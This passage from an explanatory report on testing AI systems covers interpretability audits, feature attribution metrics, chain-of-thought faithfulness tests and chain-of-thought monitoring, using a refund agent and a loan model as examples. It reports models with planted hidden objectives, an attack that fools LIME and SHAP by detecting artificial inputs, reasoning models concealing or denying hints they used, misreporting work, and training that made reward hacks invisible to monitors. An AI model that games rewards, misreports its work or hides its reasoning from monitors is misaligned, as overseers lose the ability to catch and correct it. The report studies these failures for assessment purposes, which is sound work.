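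Because the whole network always scores 1, a method could score well by proposing huge circuits. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and calculate the average distance from 1. A perfect method scores 0. On arithmetic with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the best method scored 0.00 to two decimals, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On harder school science questions, the best method scored 0.18 and random circuits scored 0.74.

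A faithful circuit may still contain the wrong parts. To check for this, the researchers trained a small model whose circuit they already knew. The best method ranked a true connection above a false one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to help find candidate connections, but a full map of the circuit would still contain many errors.

A more specific test checks a claim about what a part of the network represents. Suppose researchers claim that certain features store whether an addition requires carrying a one. For 17 + 25, the model should carry a one and answer 42. The researchers replace the features' values with those from 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32. The score is the share of such interventions that produce the predicted answer.

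For carrying, the best result was 65% on Llama-3.1 and 44% on the smaller Gemma-2, so the proposed account was at best partly right. For the answers to easy science questions, some methods reached 99% or 100%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's raw activity, averaging 70% across layers on the science questions with Gemma-2, compared with 82%. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants improved substantially on the original methods for locating such variables.

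The carrying and science-question tests exclude every case the model gets wrong, so they measure only how well researchers can explain its correct answers. A risk assessor mainly needs to understand its failures. The tasks are also much simpler than deciding on a refund, so a good score does not show that a method can explain the refund agent.

### Finding a planted flaw

Another approach is to deliberately train a flaw into a model and measure whether interpretability tools help other people find it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a language model with the hidden objective of earning high scores from the scoring system used in its training. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, test conversations and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not. The result reflects the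 teams' access and skill as well as their tools.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made such tests easier to repeat. Its 56 models each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country, and do not disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with a set of tools, which researchers can change while keeping the agent the same. The most effective tools used other AI models to generate varied prompts for the model being tested, a method that requires no understanding of that model's internals.

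Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models were easier to investigate if they had learned it from invented documents rather than example conversations, and harder to investigate if they had been better trained not to confess it. A tool's success rate may therefore be different for flaws that arise by accident.

It can also be hard to judge whether an investigator has found the exact flaw or something close to it. *Pando* (2026) avoids this problem by planting rules in the form of small decision trees. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car and have to decide whether to buy it, using a rule that depends on up to four of them. The researchers know exactly which facts should affect each answer. They do not claim that language models naturally store their decisions as trees.

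The shop could run a small test of this kind before paying for an interpretability tool. It could train ten copies of the refund agent to approve any complaint that mentions a lawyer and leave ten others unchanged. Two similar teams would then try to find the flawed copies, but only one team would have the tool. If the team with the tool finds seven and the other finds six, the difference could easily be chance. If the team with the tool also flags five of the unchanged copies as flawed and the other team flags none, the tool may be doing more harm than good.

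## Explainability: testing explanations that rank input features

A refused applicant can ask which parts of their application led to the refusal, even if nobody at the bank can follow the whole loan model. Feature attribution methods assign each input, or feature, a number for how much it contributed to that one output. Different methods can give different numbers for the same refusal, so the bank needs a way to test them.

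### One refusal, several explanations

Suppose the model refuses an applicant because of a short credit history, a nearly full credit card, late payments and several recent loan applications. The example adapts one from Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The model calculates

score = 4 × history × card + 3 × late payments + 2.5 × applications

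Each feature runs from 0, its value for an approved reference applicant, to 1, its value for the refused applicant. The reference applicant scores 0 and the refused applicant scores 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5. The bank refuses anyone above 5. A short history and a full card raise the score only in combination, and this is where the methods diverge:

- Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its reference value and records how far the score drops. It gives history 4, card 4, late payments 3 and applications 2.5. These add up to 13.5 because ablation counts the joint effect twice.
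- SHAP, which uses Shapley values from game theory, switches the features from the reference values to the applicant's values in every possible order and averages each feature's effect. History adds 4 if the card has already switched and 0 if it hasn't, so it gets 2. The full result is 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, which adds up to 9.5.
- LIME creates altered copies of the application, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. If the copies keep each of the applicant's features half of the time, history and card get 2 each. If they keep each feature 90% of the time, history and card get 3.6 each.
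- Gradient methods measure how steeply the score changes when a feature changes very slightly. Here the slopes are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. Integrated gradients, a variant, averages the slope on a straight path from the reference applicant to the refused one, which gives 2, 2, 3 and 2.5.

Plain gradients can miss an important feature if its effect has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a score of 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Integrated gradients recovers the full 0.993.

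The choice of method matters in the United States, where lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from Wells Fargo researchers that selects these reasons using a form of SHAP. If the lender gave two reasons, the procedure would name late payments and loan applications in this example. An applicant whose card balance was recorded wrongly would then have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower the score more than correcting either named factor. Ablation has a different weakness. If a short history and a full card were each enough to add the 4 points, replacing only one would not change the score, so ablation would give both a zero.

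### Tests that remove features

Most tests of faithfulness change the features that an explanation ranks highest and observe the model's output. Let f(x) be the score of application x, and let R be the explanation's top features, in this case the top two:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R replaced)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with everything except R replaced)

High comprehensiveness means removing the top features lowers the score a lot. Low sufficiency is better, despite the name, because it means the top features alone nearly reproduce the score.

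Deletion and insertion curves avoid having to choose the size of R. A deletion curve replaces the features one by one, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and plots the score after each step. A faithful ranking should make it fall quickly. An insertion curve starts from the reference applicant and adds the refused applicant's features in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. The usual summary is the area under the curve. A simpler version for n features is the average over all steps:

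deletion score = (1/n) × Σ f(x with the top k features replaced), for k = 1 to n

insertion score = (1/n) × Σ f(x with all but the top k features replaced), for k = 1 to n

The table below compares SHAP and ablation with stepwise removal. At each step, stepwise removal replaces the feature whose replacement lowers the score most, then measures the remaining features again. History and card tie at the first step. The method replaces history first, then late payments, applications and card. The score starts at 9.5 and is 5.5, 2.5, 0 and 0 after the four replacements, so the deletion score is their mean, (5.5 + 2.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2.

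| Test | SHAP (late payments, applications, history, card) | Ablation (history, card, late payments, applications) | Stepwise removal (history, late payments, applications, card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 5.5 | 4 | 7 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 4 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 5.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

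Stepwise removal scores best on comprehensiveness and deletion and worst on the other two metrics. Replacing history alone removes the whole joint effect, but history adds nothing to the score unless the card is full.

Stepwise removal also scores well on the deletion test because it picks each feature by almost the same rule as the test. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method for images directly on deletion and insertion scores. If a supplier has optimised its explanations for a test, a good result on that test is weak evidence of faithfulness, so an assessor should use a different test.

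### The value that replaces a removed feature

So far, the bank has replaced each removed feature with the reference applicant's value. Suppose it instead replaces credit history with a typical value, halfway between the two applicants' values (0.5), and leaves the other replacement values at 0. Removing history and late payments now leaves a score of 4 × 0.5 × 1 + 2.5 = 4.5, so the comprehensiveness of stepwise removal drops from 7 to 5. SHAP's top two features don't include history, so its comprehensiveness stays at 5.5. SHAP now scores better than stepwise removal, even though neither the model nor the explanations have changed.

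Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *Back to the Baseline*. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier with over 2,000 images, and the methods' deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels. They also proved that the best method can change with the replacement even for a linear model, which only multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

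Suppose a model adds 2 points per late payment and 1 point per loan application, and an applicant has one late payment and five applications. Replacing each feature in turn with zero lowers the score by 2 points for late payments and 5 for applications, so by this test applications should rank first. Adding the same small amount of random noise to each feature changes the score twice as much for late payments, so by this second test late payments should rank first.

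Insertion rankings looked more stable in Picard and colleagues' tests, but 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the model's training data. None of the existing replacement values they tested both removed the information and kept the images realistic.

Loan refusals offer better grounds for choosing a reference value. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference applicant close to the approval line, because the notice has to explain why the bank refused this person rather than approving them. The official interpretation of the US rule similarly gives the example of a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its example uses a much stronger applicant.

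### Infidelity, stability and retraining

Infidelity tests the attribution numbers themselves rather than their order:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The predicted change is the sum of the altered features' attributions, each multiplied by the size of that feature's alteration. If the bank replaces one feature at a time, ablation predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is 0. SHAP is off by 2 for history and for card, so its infidelity is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. If the bank replaces three features at a time, SHAP's infidelity is still 2, but ablation's is 8 because it counts the joint effect twice whenever history and card are both replaced. Anyone reporting infidelity therefore has to say which alterations they used.

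Stability tests whether similar applicants get similar explanations. The usual worst-case measure, called max-sensitivity, is

max-sensitivity = largest distance between the attributions for x and for any x′ within distance r of x

Instability is a problem for some image models. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks that change an image almost imperceptibly and leave the prediction nearly the same, but transform the explanation. However, stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, since a method that gives every applicant the same explanation would be perfectly stable. Some instability is also correct. In the loan example, if card use falls from 1 to 0.9, the slope for history falls from 4 to 3.6 because history matters less at that point.

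Removal followed by retraining addresses a weakness of the removal tests, which is that they run the model on unrealistic inputs. A drop in the score might reflect the model's confusion rather than the importance of the feature. The procedure has three steps:

1. Remove the features that the explanations rank highest from the training data.
2. Train a new model on what is left and measure its accuracy.
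3. Do the same after removing an equal number of random features, and compare.

If accuracy is 80% after retraining without the top-ranked features and 88% after retraining without randomly chosen ones, removing the top-ranked features lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points more. The comparison requires repeated training, and it evaluates an explanation method over many cases, so it can't verify the explanation of a single refusal. It can also miss features that the original model relied on. If the data includes both monthly and yearly income, and the original model depended entirely on monthly income, a model retrained without it can use yearly income instead, so accuracy will barely fall.

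### Disagreement between methods and between tests

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six attribution methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often gave conflicting explanations. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered such conflicts in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

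Looking at the explanations doesn't show which is right. Sarpong and Commey describe a check, proposed by Julius Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, in which researchers replace a trained model's weights with random ones. The explanation should then change substantially. Two methods that produce heat maps over images, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this check, so their maps could look convincing while revealing little about what the model had learned. The bank could run the same check on its loan model, and if late payments still appear as the reason after the weights become random, the explanation doesn't describe the model. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

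*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples, and one in five tested the method with users. The review lists 12 properties of a good explanation, known as Co-12, including correctness (faithfulness), continuity (stability) and compactness. A later review, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), sorted metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups.

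With so many metrics, a method can easily do well on one and badly on another. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on 32 datasets, using three types of model, and grouped the results by model accuracy. The table shows the range of group averages for cases that all the models got right.

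| Method | Correlation between attributions and actual changes (1 is best) | Deletion-type score (lower is better) | Average change after small input changes (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

LIME had the lowest correlation but was much more stable than Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. The three methods differed little on the deletion-type score. Pereira and colleagues note that ablation's correlation was probably high because the test alters features in much the same way as ablation does. Some of Kernel SHAP's instability may be sampling noise, since each explanation used only 200 altered copies.

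### Testing the metrics against known answers

Applying a metric to a model whose correct explanation is known can show whether the metric works. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, did this with decision trees trained on images of simple shapes. They treated the pixels a tree checked to reach its prediction as the perfect explanation. Three metrics should have scored 1, but they averaged 0.79, 0.78 and 0.22. When the shapes had textured backgrounds, which made the altered images less realistic, the averages were 0.30, 0.49 and 0.23. A fourth metric, infidelity, should have been 0 but averaged 6 on the plain images and reached 481 on one of them.

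The researchers concluded that the metrics are too unreliable for practical use. The effect of the textured backgrounds supports their concern, but the low scores could also come from how the researchers weighted the pixels. One can see which pixels a tree checked, but not how much each one mattered, so they used a measure from the tree's training as the weight. That measure need not match a pixel's effect on a particular prediction, so even a sound metric could score below 1.

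Newer work mostly tests explanation methods against known answers. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) evaluated nine methods on artificial images, time series and tables and found significant limitations. For tables, it lowered one feature by a small step and treated the change in the model's output as that feature's true importance. In the loan example, this test would make history and card the most important features, so ablation would count as right and SHAP as wrong. That result depends on changing one feature at a time.

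If a model ignores a feature completely, that feature's attribution should be zero, regardless of such decisions. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes a case of this kind in a set of small neural networks, built by hand so that exactly how each one worked was known. Its tests also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method.

Researchers can also test a metric without knowing the perfect explanation, as long as they know which of two explanations is better. *F-Fidelity* (2024) degrades an explanation method by adding increasing amounts of randomness, then checks whether a metric ranks the versions in the right order. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, including explanations in words, and measures how often a metric gives the faithful one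 the better score.

Better metrics would still not remove all the disagreement, because eight common metrics test different claims, as Shanklin and colleagues show. A list of two reasons can mean that the score depends on them (tested by comprehensiveness) or that they are enough to produce it (tested by sufficiency). Attribution numbers can also be read as predictions of how the score will change (tested by infidelity). The bank should therefore decide what to claim in its refusal letters before it chooses a metric.

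### Explanations that hide the real grounds

A developer can also build a model to mislead the explanation method. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on LIME and SHAP that Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2020. It exploits the fact that both methods run the model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. A bank that wanted to hide discrimination against women could proceed as follows:

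1. It trains a program to tell real applications from the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP create.
2. If an application looks real, the model decides by gender.
3. If it looks artificial, the model decides by income and debts.
4. LIME and SHAP mostly see the answers to artificial applications, so they report income and debts as the reasons.

A model can hide harmful behavior from LIME by detecting the altered applications LIME generates and treating them harmlessly. An auditor who runs LIME on such a model will get an explanation that makes it look harmless, even with unlimited queries. Agreement between LIME and SHAP doesn't rule this out, because the same method can fool both. Deletion tests are also vulnerable because they too use altered applications.

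The auditor should therefore start with the bank's decisions on real applications. If the bank refuses women more often than men with similar finances, a harmless-looking explanation doesn't refute that disparity. The auditor can also restrict the explanation method to realistic cases, as Sarpong and Commey suggest, or look in the code for a component that sorts applications before the model decides.

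A bank can present convenient reasons without rigging its model. In the four-feature example, it could run several standard methods and report only the one that produces the reasons it prefers. An auditor can prevent this by specifying the method, the reference applicant and the test before anyone sees the results.

### The Explainability Debt Score

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes a single figure for a whole system, the share of decisions without a good enough explanation. Each explanation gets a quality score:

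Q = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × stability

Explainability Debt Score = decisions whose best Q is below 0.75 / decisions in the sample

Confidence is the share of the variation in predictions that the top eight SHAP features account for. Consistency is the rank correlation between SHAP and LIME. Stability is how similar explanations for comparable decisions are from one week to the next.

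None of these components checks an explanation against what the model does when its inputs change. For a model with four features, the top eight include all of them, so confidence is always 1. If the explanations are also perfectly stable, Q is at least 0.7, and a consistency of 0.17 is enough to pass. SHAP and LIME could put two of the six pairs of features in opposite order, for a correlation of 0.33, and Q would still be 0.8. A developer can also raise consistency directly by making agreement between explanation methods part of the model's training, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023).

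Pathak's evidence is one year of data from a fraud detection system that processed 50,000 transactions a day. According to the paper, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 while the system's accuracy stayed the same. For transactions above $10,000, the score was 0.62. The gap between 0.23 and 0.62 is a good reason to report any such score separately for the riskiest decisions.

However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper attributes 78% of the poorly explained decisions to transactions above $10,000, which made up 12% of the volume. But 12% of 0.62 is 0.07, about a third of the overall score of 0.23. The weekly samples deliberately included a larger share of these transactions, roughly 47% by the paper's description, but 47% of 0.62 is 0.29, more than the overall score.

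The forecast has a similar problem. Pathak reports that the score was rising by 0.008 a week, and that in week 26 this trend predicted it would reach the limit of 0.25 in week 50. A straight line rising at that rate to 0.25 in week 50 would start at 0.25 − 50 × 0.008 = −0.15, but the score is a share of decisions and can't be negative. The paper's table shows an average rise of about 0.0024 a week, which would reach 0.25 around week 60. Pathak also reports that the system breached the limit in week 52, but the score that week was 0.23. With 500 decisions per sample, the margin of error is almost 4 percentage points, so the data can't clearly distinguish 0.23 from 0.25.

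Pathak, the sole author, has applied for a patent on the method and tested it on one system with one audit. The weights and the 0.75 threshold came from consultations within the project. Changing the weights by 20% reportedly moved the score by less than 0.02, but this doesn't show that a low score leads to better audit results. The paper also says that the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems took effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them.

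For a share with a clearer meaning, the bank could take a sample of refusals, replace the values of the features given as reasons with the reference applicant's values, and report how often the model would then approve the loan. In the four-feature example, replacing late payments and applications lowers the score to 4, which is an approval. Replacing history and card leaves it at 5.5, which is still a refusal, so a letter that named only those two would count as a failure.

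## Explainability: testing the reasons a language model gives

Unlike the loan model, a language model can write reasons for its answers. The refund agent may write several paragraphs of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it decides on a complaint, and then send the manager a short explanation. The model produces both texts in the same way as any other text, and nothing checks them against the computation behind the decision, even though they read like reports of how the agent decided.

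*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) points out that training shapes a model's reasoning to help it reach high-scoring answers, not to inform a reader. The text can therefore leave out real influences or justify a decision after the fact. Suppose the agent refuses a refund because the customer was rude, but writes that the vase showed signs of use. The manager can confirm that the vase was used, but can't tell from the text that this made no difference to the decision.

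### The hint test

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test in 2023. As Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts, they added features to the prompt that favoured one answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations never mentioned the added feature. Young's own version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
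2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. In those cases, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

This gives two measures:

influence rate = answers that switch to the hinted one / all hinted questions

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / switched answers

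Suppose the shop takes 200 complaints that the refund agent approved and adds a note to each saying that a colleague would refuse it. The agent now refuses 50 and mentions the colleague in 20 of those. The influence rate is 50/200, or 25%, and the faithfulness rate is 20/50, or 40%. In the other 30 cases, 15% of the 200, the note changed the decision, but the manager would not learn this from the agent's reasoning.

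The share of hinted questions on which a model switches its answer without acknowledging the hint is also worth reporting, because the faithfulness rate doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. In Young's tests, the faithfulness rate was 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash and 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. But Qwen followed hints about twice as often (44.6% against 22.4%), so the share of unacknowledged switches was about 14% for both.

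An agent whose decisions vary from run to run will sometimes change its decision even when the hint has no influence. Young reduced this problem by using settings that make the output as repeatable as possible. The shop could also run the complaints twice without the note and count how many decisions change.

### Rates for reasoning models

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Young reports that they used six types of hint and found faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When further training taught models to exploit hints for a higher score, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and still used the hint. However,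 *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models.

Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions on academic subjects. The table shows the average faithfulness rate for five types of hint, measured by two methods. A sixth type, which moved the hinted answer to the top of the list, rarely changed a model's answer.

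| What the hint tells the model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
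| All five types | 69.7% | 82.6% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and their size explained little of the difference. The hints with the lowest rates most resemble what a refund agent encounters, such as a customer writing "your colleague already promised me a refund".

Both methods judged the same 10,276 switched answers. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any reasoning with a telltale phrase, such as "professor believes", and sent only the rest to three other language models. Reasoning that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on different grounds could therefore pass the second method and fail the first. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from third to ninth, although Young writes that the ranking of models stays stable. Since no human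 labelled the answers, the study can't show which method is more accurate.

The wording of the hints may also affect the result. Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, but the judge may also have been more lenient, and the supplier may have updated the model. Faithfulness rates are therefore comparable only if they were measured with the same hints and the same judge.

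The result also depends on which text the tester reads. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but there is little reason to discuss the hint in a short answer to a multiple-choice question. Either way, a manager at the shop who receives only the agent's final explanation will miss much of what the reasoning contains.

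### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test can count an explanation as unfaithful when it is only incomplete. A model's answer results from a vast number of simultaneous calculations, and any readable text must leave most of them out. The stated reasoning may still be true even if it omits the hint.

Researchers ran the hint test on three small language models and rated at least 80% of the switched answers unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those answers. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and up to 60% in one. In another, they made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. For one of the three models, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

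These results show that the reasoning often contributes to the answer, but it can still omit the cause the manager needs to know. If the colleague's note leads the agent to look for faults in the complaint, and the agent refuses because of those faults, the reasoning can pass both tests without mentioning the note.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question. If n samples switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the probability that at least one of k samples mentions it is

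faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 samples of which 2 mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.2 and faithful@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. In the experiment, one model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16 when the hint came from a professor. The other two stayed below 0.5, and for hints in metadata or visual markers, more samples made little difference.

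The paper takes the rise as a sign that the single samples were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the measure rises with k whenever some samples mention the hint. If each sample had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 samples would include at least one mention 89% of the time. The manager reads one chain of thought per complaint, so faithful@1 is the relevant figure.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

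A tester can check whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in other cases, rather than looking for one planted influence. This applies counterfactual simulation, which researchers have used to test people's understanding of a model, to the model's own explanations. If the agent writes that it refused a refund because delivery was 45 days ago, a reader will expect it to approve the same complaint when delivery was 10 days ago. If it still refuses, the explanation was misleading or left out another reason.

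As in the tests on people, the score needs a baseline. If readers predict 70 of 100 altered cases correctly without the explanations and 82 with them, the explanations raise their accuracy by 12 percentage points.

The choice of alterations determines what the test can detect. Zaman and Srivastava note that a reader may be able to reproduce a prediction from reasoning that never mentions the hint. But if the tester removes only the colleague's note, a reader whose explanation omitted the note will wrongly expect another refusal. The hint test is in effect a simulation test with this one alteration.

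### What a monitor can detect

Many companies want to use the reasoning more narrowly, to catch bad behaviour. A monitor, often a second language model, reads the agent's reasoning and flags suspicious cases. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses the company's earlier definition of monitorability, the degree to which one can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it similarly and includes evidence from actions and outputs.

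The basic measures are the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose testers know that the agent broke the refund policy in 50 of 1,000 test cases. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning flags 40 of those 50 cases and 19 of the other 950, so its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 2%. If a monitor that is given only the agent's actions detects 25 of the 50 (50%) at the same false-alarm rate, access to the reasoning raises the detection rate by 30 percentage points.

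Reasoning can help a monitor even when it is incomplete. If the agent writes "this is past the deadline, but the customer is threatening a bad review, so I'll pay", the monitor can flag the payment even if other things also influenced it. Conversely, reasoning that mentions every hint in a faithfulness test might not reveal a broken rule. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone for detecting reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. This worked even when the monitor was a weaker model than the one it watched.

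Monitors do worse when the model does not write about the behaviour. According to *why do models task game*, an analysis mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, models that misreport their work often show no plan to do so in their reasoning. The refund agent might write in its reasoning only that it will now summarise its work, then claim to have checked the delivery date. A monitor would find nothing to flag in that reasoning, but the log of tool calls would show that the agent never looked up the order. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

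Some scores rate the text rather than the monitor's success. Anwar and colleagues had a language model grade reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the output) and for legibility (whether a person can understand it). The monitorability score is the geometric mean:

monitorability = √(coverage × legibility)

Perfectly legible reasoning scores √(4 × 1) = 2 if its coverage is 1, and 0 if its coverage is 0. On a set of science questions, GPT-OSS-120B's average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after researchers trained it to reason more briefly. A company that shortens reasoning to save money may therefore make its agent harder to monitor. But the score doesn't measure whether anyone can catch a particular behaviour, so it can't replace the detection rate.

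In its 2026 study, OpenAI tracks two other indirect measures: how well a model performs without written reasoning, and how well it can control the content of that reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI considers both imperfect but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

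凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the institute's tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Most refund decisions are much easier than such problems, so an agent built on a model like this might not need to write down any of the considerations behind them.

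### A penalty on written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe what happened at Google when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and not part of any production model. Over its course:

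- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking much less. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start (11 of them silent), there were 126 at the end (46 of them silent), so the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

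In a comparable run scored without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop, although the comparison covers only two runs. Anwar and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme case by training a small model to evade a monitor. The monitor then flagged 1.4% of the model's hacks and 2.9% of its honest solutions.

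Monitorability scores and faithfulness rates lose their meaning once developers train a model on them. A developer could train a model to mention every hint of the usual types, and it would score close to 100% on faithfulness without becoming more open about anything else. An assessor should therefore ask whether any reward or penalty in training depended on the model's reasoning, even by accident. The assessor also needs a way to identify bad behaviour without relying on the reasoning. Google could calculate the share of silent hacks only because it could recognise hacks in the solutions themselves.

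### Using the tests on a refund agent

One argument for these tests is their low cost. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge all 10,276 switched answers, about half a cent each. The tests require access only to the model's reasoning, not its weights, and a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch misconduct that the actions alone don't reveal.

The main argument against hint tests is that the hints are artificial. Few real complaints include an answer key, and a model may treat obvious hints differently from the influences present in real use. Young cites work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues that found frequent unfaithful reasoning even without artificial hints. But the rate measured in an artificial test may not apply to real complaints.

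Failing to mention a hint can also be harmless. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints in 94.6% of cases and helpful ones in less than 2%. If a colleague correctly notes that an order arrived late, and the agent approves the refund without mentioning the note, the customer still gets the right decision. An assessor should therefore keep a separate count of unmentioned hints that led to a wrong decision.

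The shop can make the test more realistic by planting cues that occur in the complaints it receives, such as a threat of a bad review or a claim that an employee promised a refund. The test will need many complaints, because only those where the decision switches count towards the faithfulness rate. If 50 of 500 decisions switch and the reasoning mentions the cue in 30 of them, the rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

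## Reliability: consistency, robustness, confidence and severity of errors

A refund agent can give honest reasons and still pay the wrong amount. Accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed, is the usual measure of performance, but two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one agent always handles the same 90% of complaints correctly and always fails on the rest, while another has a 90% chance of success on every complaint. If the shop submits one complaint to the second agent eight times, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all eight succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The shop can learn which complaints the first agent gets wrong and send them to an employee, but it can't do this with the second agent, which can fail on any complaint.

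### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

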